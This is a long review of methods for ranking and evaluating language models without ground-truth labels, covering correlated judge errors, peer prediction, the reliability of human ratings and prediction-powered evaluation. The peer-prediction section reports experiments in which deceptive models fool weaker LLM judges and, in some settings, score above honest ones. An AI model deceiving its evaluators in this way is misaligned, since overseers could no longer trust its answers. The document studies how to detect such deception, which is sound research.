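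This check can't catch a misconception that all the models share. Suppose the popular answer is wrong on a fifth of the questions, and three models give it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, departing from it at random. The formula estimates their accuracies at 90%, 80% and 70%, but the true figures are 74%, 68% and 62%. A fourth model that is always right gives the popular answer only 80% of the time, so the formula ranks it below the first model, which is wrong on 26% of the questions, and the fourth-model check still passes.

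Gorbett and colleagues prove a similar result for two models that each judge a claim and its opposite. When the models agree, their verdicts can be the same whichever claim is true, so an evaluator can't tell from the verdicts alone whether both models are right or both are wrong.

### Voting out the weakest model

Long answers rarely match word for word, so an evaluator needs another way to count agreement. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) takes three models at a time and has each one judge the other two. A judge's vote can go to whichever answer is closer to its own, so the judge doesn't have to assess either answer. The idea is that an expert and a reasonably knowledgeable person can both spot a novice.

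Their proof replaces independence with a large gap in accuracy. Let the accuracies be $a_1 > a_2 > a_3$, and let $m$ be the largest share of prompts on which any two of the models give the same wrong answer. The two better models must both be right on at least $a_1 + a_2 - 1$ of the prompts, and the weakest can match either of them on at most $a_3 + m$. Both therefore vote against it whenever

$$a_3 < a_1 + a_2 - 1 - m$$

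If the two better models have accuracies of 90% and 80% and $m$ is 10%, the third model's accuracy must be below 60%. The method can succeed even when this condition isn't met, and it correctly votes out model 3 in the example with independent errors. But when models 2 and 3 share mistakes, they agree with each other more than with model 1, so the method votes out model 1, the best model.

A greedy version ranks a longer list by repeatedly dropping the worst of three models and bringing in the next. A full version compares every possible triplet and gives more weight to the votes of models that win more often. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested both on news summaries by 40 models, measuring closeness by shared two-word sequences. They compared the results with a ranking based on reference summaries, using rank-biased overlap, which gives extra weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical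 rankings. With 3,000 articles from one dataset, the full version scored 0.889 and the greedy one 0.885. A simpler method, which builds an answer key from the models' most common answers, scored 0.805. Both versions also scored slightly higher than an LLM judge, but the difference was smaller than the spread between trials.

Closeness to a reference summary is a questionable standard of quality, so these figures are better evidence that the method can recover a ranking than that it finds the best summaries. In a small test that used human judgments instead, three annotators chose the best answers from four versions of a chatbot, and the method's ranking matched theirs except that it swapped the middle two. A random ranking would do at least that well one time in six.

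The triplet method did badly on multiple-choice questions with very few options, because weak models often chose the same wrong answer and voted for each other. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore recommend it for long answers, where models can be wrong in more ways.

### Choosing which models vote

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonerRank*, call the failure of triplets a "Triplet Kangaroo Court", in which two models with the same biases overrule the third. Their own method tries to let only the better models vote. Each model has to give an answer, a series of reasoning steps, supporting evidence and a conclusion. It loses points for missing parts and earns them for coherence, which has two components:

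$$C_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\text{sim}(r_i, r_{i+1}) \qquad C_{\text{evidence}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \text{sim}(r_i, e_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is a reasoning step, $e_j$ is a piece of evidence, and sim measures how close two texts are in meaning. The most common answer among the highest-scoring models becomes the answer key for each question, and ReasonerRank orders all the models by how often their answers match the key.

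This assumes that coherent reasoning goes with accurate answers. The formula is a crude test of coherence, since a model that repeated one sentence at every step would get full marks for the first component. Even so, ReasonerRank beat the alternatives on three sets of questions with known answers. The figures are again rank-biased overlaps, this time with the models' order by accuracy:

| Questions | Majority vote | Full triplets | Greedy triplets | ReasonerRank |
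|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), 14 models | 0.797 | 0.782 | 0.766 | 0.831 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 14 models | 0.721 | 0.531 | 0.585 | 0.767 |
| GSM8K (word problems), 10 models | 0.515 | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.831 |

Zhang and colleagues treat 0.5 as roughly the score of a random order, so the coherence scores contributed little on MMLU, where they gave an overlap of only 0.465 for the 14 models without the vote. In a test with 16 models, the overlap was 0.818 when the top six voted and 0.795 when 15 voted. Most of the success on MMLU came from ordinary majority voting, though the choice of voters seems to have mattered much more on GSM8K. The number of voters also affected the result. In the same 16-model test, four voters gave 0.711 and seven gave 0.823, and an evaluator without labels would not know which number to use.

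### Rewarding informative answers

Voting rewards answers that match the majority. A peer reviewer who notices a flaw that everyone else missed will agree with the other reviewers less, despite having written the better review. *Peer prediction*, a method from economics, instead rewards an answer for how much it helps predict what others say. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, so in principle an informed minority can score higher than the majority.

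Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this idea into a metric called GEM. It scores a candidate's review $x$ of a research paper against another reviewer's text $y$, which doesn't have to be especially good:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

A language model supplies both probabilities. Suppose it gives the second reviewer's complaint about a missing experiment a probability of 2% without the candidate's review and 10% with it. The score is then log 5, or about 1.6. If the candidate wrote only that the paper was interesting, the probability would hardly change and the score would be close to 0. The average score over many papers estimates the *mutual information* between the two sets of reviews, which is how much one set helps predict the other.

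One review can also make another easier to predict because they share a style or repeat the same abstract. GEM therefore first uses GPT-4o to rewrite both reviews in a standard style. A variant, GEM-S, also shows the abstract to the model that estimates the probabilities, so repeating the abstract doesn't raise the score.

The theory assumes that the two reviews are independent once the paper is fixed, and that the language model's probabilities are nearly right. Under these assumptions, a review that is just a noisier version of another can score at most slightly higher. Xu and colleagues call the assumption strong and rely on experiments for most of their evidence. On about 180 student reviews that an instructor had graded, GEM-S had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the grades, compared with 0.54 for a GPT-4o judge.

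The judge was much easier to manipulate. Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews of 300 papers from a 2023 machine-learning conference with reviews that a language model had invented from the abstracts alone. This raised the judge's scores by 0.72 standard deviations and lowered GEM-S by 0.57. Adding meaningless sentences significantly raised the judge's scores too, but not those of GEM or GEM-S.

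When Xu and colleagues used GEM to rank language models as reviewers, larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same family, and several beat the human reviewers. But the human reviewers ranked first once the metric gave no credit for strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had already stated. GEM also requires human reviews for comparison. The researchers warn that if every reference came from GPT-4o, the metric might unfairly rank GPT-4o first.

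*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses almost the same formula to compare models with one another. A separate "expert" model, often much weaker, predicts one model's answer with and without seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the improvement in the prediction. If all the models have the same expectations about how answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives the models higher scores.

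On 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, larger Llama models generally got higher scores. The correlation between scores and accuracy varied widely by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Weak experts often worked better than strong ones. Scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the correctness of individual answers when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can already solve the problem learns little from other answers.

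Peer prediction was also good at exposing lies. LLM judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100 times. But with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert held up better. The guarantee covers a model that lies alone, and it doesn't cover sincere mistakes. If most models have learned the same myth, a model that repeats it is being honest, and its answer helps predict what the others will say.

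*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses a language model to detect whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same document, rather than to judge which is better. The score is the share of same-source pairs it recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. Rewording an honest response can't add information about the source, so it shouldn't raise the score. When the researchers tampered with responses, the method separated faithful from problematic ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for LLM judges. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that models could still raise their scores by adding material that overlaps but isn't useful.

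### How often models make the same mistake

All these methods work worse when models share mistakes, and recent studies have found that models share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

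The problem extends beyond multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$,

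$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The difficulty of the questions explained only 7% of this gap. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Disagreement among people was moderate or high on two thirds of the questions, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. But nine judges were also worth only two independent votes on RewardBench's pairs of answers.

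Shared mistakes can leave a ranking correct if they raise every model's agreement by a similar amount, which may be why majority voting did fairly well on MMLU. Extra agreement among the most accurate models could even help keep them at the top. A model that is better than all the others is the most likely to be ranked too low. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the key overrated models less accurate than that model and underrated more accurate ones. The ranking is therefore least reliable for an evaluator looking for a new best model.

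The same problem affects the check on the metric. If the metric uses an LLM judge that shares the ranked models' misconceptions, the metric and the ranking can agree because both are wrong in the same way. A stable ranking doesn't rule out shared errors either. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues had eight models evaluate one another over several rounds and reported 70.7% consistency in the top places, but models that share a mistake can repeat it in every round.

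### What defenders can do about shared errors

Choosing models from different developers may only slightly reduce how often they accept the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using a simple classifier to infer each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family.

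Their formula shows why the gain is so small. If two models wrongly accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the less correlated model accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, the share goes back up to 9.8%. Choosing a less correlated model is therefore worthwhile only if it is about as accurate as the one it replaces.

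Defenders can also model the correlations between judges. Kohli cites CARE, a 2025 method that does this and cuts the error in the judges' combined verdicts by up to 25%. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates the models' quality and each judge's reliability, but not the correlations between judges. That may not be enough, because in the three-model example, the two models that share mistakes look the most reliable. Kohli found that Dawid–Skene and weighting judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

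Contradictions can prove some shared errors without labels. If a model accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater, one of those answers must be wrong, and a second model that accepts both claims shares the error. Gorbett and colleagues used such contradictions on three datasets to show that at least 2% to 11% of the claims two models both accepted were false. The actual share was 8% to 37%, because most shared errors were consistent and produced no contradiction.

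The most convincing reply is to label a few answers. In the three-model example, the formula puts model 2's accuracy at 97%, so model 2 should get one or two of 50 random questions wrong. It would actually get about ten wrong, which is enough to reject the estimate. Fifty labels would not settle which model is best, since model 1 would lead model 2 by only about five questions. Qiu and colleagues similarly use a small set of tasks with known answers to choose the expert model, and Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against correct answers.

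Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and others that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of labels required by more than half. This is usually the situation when the model under test is the best one available.

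## Do human ratings still set a usable standard?

Fifty labelled answers can expose a bad ranking only if the labels are correct. If an LLM judge agrees with a panel of raters on 65% of answers, a developer would normally conclude that the judge is poor, but the raters may have disagreed among themselves because the question had two reasonable answers, or they may have missed errors that the judge caught. In either case, a better judge could get a lower agreement figure than a worse one. Critics of human ratings think this now happens often enough to undermine the usual way of validating metrics. Defenders reply that people still notice differences that automatic metrics miss.

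For years, researchers responded to doubts about human raters by finding better ones. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined Microsoft's claim that its translation system had matched human translators. Professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and they saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations. Freitag and colleagues later found much the same when they replaced crowd workers with professionals. The recent criticisms are harder to answer this way because they also apply to careful, qualified raters.

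### When more than one rating is reasonable

A rater asked whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may find either answer defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, in which the rater has to pick one label. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable.

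Forced choice can make a good judge look bad. In this invented example, a group of people and two LLM judges assess one comment, and the percentages for each judge come from asking it the same question many times:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Picks "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
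| Judge A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Judge A interprets the comment exactly as people do and differs only in its forced choices. When both labels seem reasonable, people choose "not toxic" and judge A chooses "toxic". Judge B treats the comment as unambiguous, but its forced choices match people's perfectly, so the usual validation would select it. If a website wanted to hide comments that at least half of people would accept calling toxic, judge A would correctly hide this one and judge B would leave it up.

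The forced choices alone can't reveal the problem. If $o$ is the share of people who pick "toxic", and $\beta$ is the share of the others who would also have accepted that label, then

$$\text{share who accept "toxic"} = o + \beta(1-o)$$

In the example, 80 of every 100 people picked "not toxic", and 50 of those 80 would have accepted either label. So $\beta$ is 50/80 = 0.625, and the formula gives 0.2 + 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.7. But the forced choices would have been the same for any $\beta$ from 0 to 1. The full model of Guerdan and colleagues also allows for raters who overlook a label through inattention.

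They tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent, with nine commercial language models as judges. They then used the selected judges to decide which outputs to block and to estimate how many outputs had a given property. Judges selected by standard validation performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

This worst case depends partly on an assumption. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to try a range of values for the human $\beta$. They based the range on the language models, which they could question in both formats. For summary fluency, the models' values ran from 0.1 to 0.53. If people see two reasonable answers less often than the models do, the usual method may cause less harm than the largest figure suggests. The method can still go wrong even if people never see two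 reasonable answers, because the models then handle doubt differently from people.

Human judgements can remain the standard with a fairly easy change to how evaluators collect them. Evaluators can add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or have people rate about 100 items in both formats and use those ratings to estimate $\beta$ for the rest. In the experiments, the second approach worked almost as well as knowing $\beta$ exactly.

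How often forced choice leads to a wrong ranking of models is less clear, and Guerdan and colleagues did not set out to measure it. A judge that calls every doubtful comment toxic will overstate how toxic all the models are, but it may still rank them correctly if each writes about as many borderline comments. A model that often writes sarcastically would be at a disadvantage because more of its comments would be borderline.

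### Disagreement that averaging cannot remove

Disagreement between raters matters less if it is random, because averaging removes most of it. If two raters' scores typically have a correlation of $r$, the average scores of two separate panels with $k$ raters each should have a correlation of

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula, which test designers use to work out how many questions a test needs, also predicts how closely panels of raters should agree. If individual raters correlate at 0.45, the average ratings of two panels of five should correlate at 0.80, and those of two panels of ten at 0.89. A metric validated against a single rater would therefore look much worse than the same metric validated against a panel.

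Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* that collecting more ratings does not resolve disagreement about emotional support. They estimate that human agreement stops improving at about 0.45, and cite earlier research in which agreement stayed low even with 100 ratings per item and depended on the raters' identity and culture. If half of readers want sympathy after a bereavement and the other half want practical help, adding raters only gives a more precise average of two incompatible preferences. An evaluator would do better to report a separate ranking for each group.

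Huang and colleagues built a metric they could validate without human ratings. Five LLM judges from different model families scored conversations on qualities such as knowing when not to give advice. The researchers then checked whether the judges agreed, whether the findings held up with other judges, and whether the scores reproduced a known order of capability. The judges' correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.63 individually and were about 0.84 when pooled, which Huang and colleagues describe as at or above the human ceiling.

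That comparison is unfair to people because it pools five LLM judges but treats human raters individually. If human disagreement were random, five people with an individual correlation of 0.45 would reach 0.80 when pooled, so most of the judges' advantage could come from pooling. LLM judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did.

The evidence that the metric matches human experience is weak. On conversations between people, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the human supporters' ratings of their own work. Kendall's tau, which handles the many tied ratings better, was 0.15. Tau is usually the lower of the two measures, but rarely by so much. The supporters were not using the metric's rubric, so the low figure may be due to their ratings as much as to the metric. Huang and colleagues accept that their checks don't replace a trial in which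 people use the same rubric.

In one of their experiments, rewriting the rubric so that judges counted specific behaviours reduced the spread between strong LLM judges' scores by 85%, though a weak judge barely improved. This suggests that a vague question caused much of the strong judges' disagreement, and the same may be true of people. But counting behaviours such as unwanted suggestions measures something narrower than whether a conversation comforted anyone.

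LLM judges are not always more consistent than people. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), LLM judges gave the same texts different scores from one run to the next, and in the worst cases the scores were almost arbitrary. But Norman and colleagues found judges that reproduced their scores almost perfectly, so researchers have to check each judge's consistency.

### Human annotators in the ranking of metrics

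It seems odd to treat human ratings as the standard if a metric agrees with the official human ratings better than another person does. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) tested this in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* by ranking human annotators alongside translation metrics, using the same scoring method for both. The best metrics often ranked level with the annotators or higher.

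Agreement between two annotators is a poor upper limit for a metric. A metric whose scores contain less random error can correlate better with either annotator than they do with each other, without capturing more about translation quality. Suppose two annotators' scores each equal the true quality plus independent random error, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.45. Each annotator's correlation with true quality is then $\sqrt{0.45}$, or 0.67, so a perfect metric would have a correlation of 0.67 with either annotator. A metric with a correlation of only 0.8 with true quality would still reach 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.54, which is above 0.45.

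A metric can also agree closely with annotators because it repeats their mistakes. Developers train many translation metrics on earlier annotators' ratings, so the metrics may learn mistakes that annotators share, such as overlooking fluent mistranslations.

Where people rank against metrics also depends on how researchers measure agreement. In Dilanni and Deutsch's tests, extra rounds of human annotation ranked first on one measure but not on another. So the findings of Proietti and colleagues don't establish that metrics now judge translations better than people, but they do create a practical problem for meta-evaluation. Once two metrics both agree with the official ratings as well as another annotator would, a small difference in their agreement may reflect only which one is closer to the particular annotators who produced those ratings.

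### Human translations as a standard

Many translation metrics compare a system's output with a human reference translation, on the assumption that the reference is correct and better than the output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, checked this assumption against WMT's expert campaigns, in which professionals had marked errors in both the references and the machine translations. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year, the Japanese–Chinese reference ranked second of 15 entries, the English–Spanish reference eighth of 15, and two English–German references sixth and ninth of 19.

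The experts marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair and year. The ranks are better evidence of decline than these percentages, because in 2022 the experts found errors in 86% of the English–Chinese reference segments and still ranked that reference first.

Kim, Park and Kim tested whether such errors mislead metrics. They took 705 references in each of three languages (German, Chinese and Korean) and damaged every one in seven ways. Some changes introduced typing errors or reversed the meaning of a sentence. In another, GPT-5.5 swapped names, so that a painting by Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso. They left the machine translation being scored unchanged. A metric failed if it scored the translation higher against the damaged reference than against the original.

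The metrics rarely failed on most of the changes, but they failed more often on swapped names. The failure rate for swapped names was 98% for the character-matching metric chrF and 95% for BERTScore, compared with 27% for xCOMET and 23% for MetricX, which were both trained on human ratings. When the researchers ranked nine translation systems, errors in names changed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

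The chrF figure needs checking. Replacing a name that the translation had copied correctly should slightly reduce the characters it shares with the reference, but chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. Names alone can hardly account for that, so the altered references may have differed from the originals in other ways too. *REBEAL* also goes too far in concluding that no metric detects swapped names, since xCOMET and MetricX gave better scores with the correct reference in most cases. But a metric that misses about a quarter of swapped names is still a poor guide for translating contracts or medical records.

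These results weaken the case for human references much more than the case for human ratings. Professional translators provided the evidence that the references had fallen behind by marking errors. When native speakers saw a source sentence with the original and damaged references side by side, they preferred the original 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. A translator working under time pressure may write a worse translation than the best machine and still be able to tell which of two translations contains the wrong name.

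### What people saw and similarity features missed

Some recent evidence from outside translation supports the use of human ratings. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people each rated ten AI systems' answers to 62 open-ended questions on subjects including mathematics, coding and safety. They used a five-point scale to rate how faithful each answer was to a reference written by experts. The researchers converted the 29,140 ratings into a deviation score, from 0% for a perfect match to 100%.

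Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had deviations of 47% and 49%, while the other eight systems all fell between 78% and 81%. Automatic features such as closeness in meaning, shared words and relative length explained less than 2% of the variation in human ratings. The gap of more than 33 points between Claude and ChatGPT shrank to 1.2 points on the automatic measures. Using machine learning to combine the features produced worse predictions than giving every answer the average score.

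If the ratings reflect quality, an evaluator who relied on text similarity would have missed a very large difference. But the automatic features were a weak comparison because they did not include an LLM judge. Each question also had only one reference answer, so a correct answer that took a different approach could score badly. This may explain why the average rating for eight leading systems was close to "mostly unfaithful". Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure closeness to one expert answer rather than quality.

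The ratings also may not have been fully blind. Each participant put all the questions to all ten systems and collected the answers. The researchers removed the systems' names before the rating stage, but participants may have recognised answers they had copied or a system's usual style. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which both used GPT-5.2, had nearly equal scores, as they should have, but this is weak reassurance because six other systems scored about the same.

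People were no better than the automatic features at ordering those eight systems. A statistical test showed that every pair was within five points, and the order changed when the researchers resampled the data. With only ten systems in two widely separated groups, the results mostly just separate the top two from the rest. That helps a buyer choosing among all ten, but it is of little use for checking whether a metric can rank close competitors.

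Even good human ratings are hard to keep up to date. *EuroExec* (2026), an expert-evaluated benchmark of business decisions, calls human evaluation the best way to assess open-ended work but warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding new models also becomes harder as the original experts move on. Directly comparing a new model's score from one panel with an old model's score from another would mix differences between models with differences between panels.

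### Using a metric to save human ratings

An evaluator can use a metric to get more out of a small number of human ratings, rather than to replace them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call this *prediction-powered evaluation*. A metric scores two systems on a large number of inputs, and people rate both systems on a small random sample of them. The evaluator uses the ratings to estimate the metric's error and correct its scores on the inputs that nobody rated.

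Let $h_j$ be the difference between the two systems' human scores on input $j$, and $f_j$ the difference between their metric scores. With $L$ rated inputs and $U$ unrated ones, the estimated difference between the systems is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} f_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}}\left(h_j-\lambda f_j\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how much weight the metric gets. If it is 0, the formula reduces to the average of the human ratings.

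Suppose an LLM judge puts model A ahead of model B by an average of 3 points on 5,000 prompts that people haven't rated. On 200 other prompts, people put A ahead by 1 point and the judge puts it ahead by 2.5, so the judge overstates A's lead by 1.5 points. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the evaluator subtracts this 1.5 from 3 and estimates A's lead at 1.5 points.

This corrects even a badly biased judge. If the judge gave A another 10 points on every prompt, its lead on the unrated prompts would rise to 13. The judge's lead on the rated prompts would also rise by 10, so the correction would cancel the increase exactly. For any fixed $\lambda$, the expected value of the estimate is

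$$\lambda E[f] + E[h] - \lambda E[f] = E[h]$$

which is the true difference in human scores. The cancellation requires the rated inputs to be a random sample from the same pool as the others. If people rated only the short answers, the judge's error on short answers might be a bad guide to its error on long ones.

The metric's usefulness therefore depends on its random errors, not its bias. With the best value of $\lambda$ and many more unrated than rated inputs, the metric reduces the variance of the estimate by about $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between $h_j$ and $f_j$ across inputs. The evaluator can collect fewer human ratings by the same proportion without losing precision. If $r$ is 0.6, the reduction is 36%, so 640 rated inputs give the same precision as 1,000 would without the metric. If $r$ is 0.3, the reduction is only 9%. With fewer unrated inputs, the variance falls by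 $r^2 U/(L+U)$, which is 29% instead of 36% for 200 rated and 800 unrated inputs if $r$ is 0.6.

Gao and colleagues average $r^2$ over all pairs of systems to get the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*, which they propose as a new way to compare metrics. It favors different properties from the measures of agreement that WMT uses. A constant bonus for one system's style can reverse the order of two close systems, but it would not lower the saving ratio because it does not affect the correlation. A metric that tended to reverse people's preferences could also score well, because the ratio squares the correlation. Such a metric would rank systems badly on its own, but combining it with human ratings would still reduce the number of ratings needed.

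Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. They treated the average human scores for each full dataset as the truth, then repeatedly drew samples of 20 to 200 rated inputs and 800 unrated ones. Used alone, GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone. BLEU narrowed the intervals much less than MetricX did.

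The saving ratio also separated metrics more clearly than soft pairwise accuracy did. On the 2022 English–German data, 412 of 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly under the saving ratio, compared with 306 under soft pairwise accuracy. The saving ratio's rankings were also more stable when the researchers used only some of the data.

Evaluators comparing two systems should have people rate both on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others and the shared difficulty cancels out. Using different inputs for each system increased the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With very few rated inputs, the standard significance test can also produce too many false positives. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences between the two systems' ratings, is safer but needs a larger difference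 to reach significance.

The 30% figure is a strong argument against relying on a metric alone, even one that agrees fairly well with people. Prediction-powered evaluation lowers the cost of using human ratings as the standard, but it is unbiased only as an estimate of what the raters would have said. If every rater misses the same kind of error, the estimate will miss it too. Gao and colleagues don't model disagreement between raters, and Guerdan and colleagues warn that such methods inherit any distortion from forced-choice ratings.

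### When the judge is no better than the model

Savings in human labels are smallest where evaluators most need them. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove the result Kohli cites, that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed. They found even smaller savings in their experiments.

A simple example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model and a judge each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each gets 900 right, and they never make the same mistake. The judge marks the model's answer as correct if it matches the judge's own. It rejects 200 answers: 100 that the model got wrong, and 100 that the model got right but the judge got wrong. Because the judge is right no more often than the model, it rejects at least one correct answer for every error it catches, so at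 most half of its rejections are real errors. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by 44%.

A judge saves far fewer labels when it shares the model's mistakes. If the model and the judge each make 100 mistakes, 50 of them on the same questions, the judge accepts those 50 wrong answers and catches only the other 50. The saving falls to about 20%, even though the judge is as accurate as before. An evaluator testing a possible new best model should therefore expect to pay for most of the labels.

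Giving the judge information that the model lacked may get around the limit. In the *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 inputs, in 109 languages, that are difficult for leading systems to translate. For each input, contributors wrote rules describing what a translation has to get right, and other contributors reviewed the rules. One input is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. A judge that had made the same mistake might miss it in another system's translation, but it can easily check the translation when given a rule stating that the nurses are men.

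This approach still depends on people, but they specify the errors in advance instead of rating every output. New models can be tested against the same rules without the original experts, and a score of 70% means that the model satisfied all the rules on 70% of the inputs. Zouhar and colleagues caution that the benchmark contains deliberately difficult examples and that its rules may not cover every aspect of a good translation. A higher score can therefore show that a model avoids more of these known errors, but that model may still be worse at translating ordinary text.

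## Does detecting a known gap show that a metric can rank other models?

A metric that detects known errors may still do worse on ordinary comparisons. Gautam and colleagues knew which model in each pair was safer because someone had removed the other's tendency to refuse requests. An agency choosing between two current models doesn't know which is safer. Both will refuse most dangerous requests, and they may differ in length, tone, caution and knowledge. Critics doubt that success on pairs with a known gap justifies trusting a metric to choose between such models.

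This problem is hard to avoid because evaluators usually know which of two models is better only when the gap is large or they created it themselves. A large gap may be too easy to detect to be a useful test, and an artificial one may be unlike any gap between real models.

### Large gaps and small ones

Large gaps matter most when the aim is to rank a varied group. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that it beats item $j$ at

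$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

If the strengths of two items differ by 0.1, the better item wins only 52% of the time, so picking the weaker one is very weak evidence against the judge. If they differ by 3, the better item wins 95% of the time, so picking the weaker one is probably a mistake that will distort the ranking.

Brocai and Becker tested this with six small LLM judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 graded student essays. Each judge compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and they recorded how often it chose the same text. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the quarter of pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge's ranking matched people's. For the closest quarter, the correlation was about 0.25. One judge, Gemma 3 4B, was consistent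 on only 9% of the closest pairs of school texts, yet its ranking was nearly as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 72%.

This is a good defence of using known-gap tests to sort strong models from weak ones. It is much weaker when comparing only two leading models, because they are close in quality. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as models become more alike.

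A metric can look good mainly because most pairs of systems in the validation set are easy to rank. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared metrics with human ratings of 16 summarisation systems. BERTScore's Kendall's tau was 0.77 over all pairs of systems but 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. For ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, tau was 0.08 on pairs less than 0.5 points apart, and zero on a second dataset. Recent papers had reported an average improvement of 0.5 points, so ROUGE-1 was close to useless for the comparisons researchers were making.

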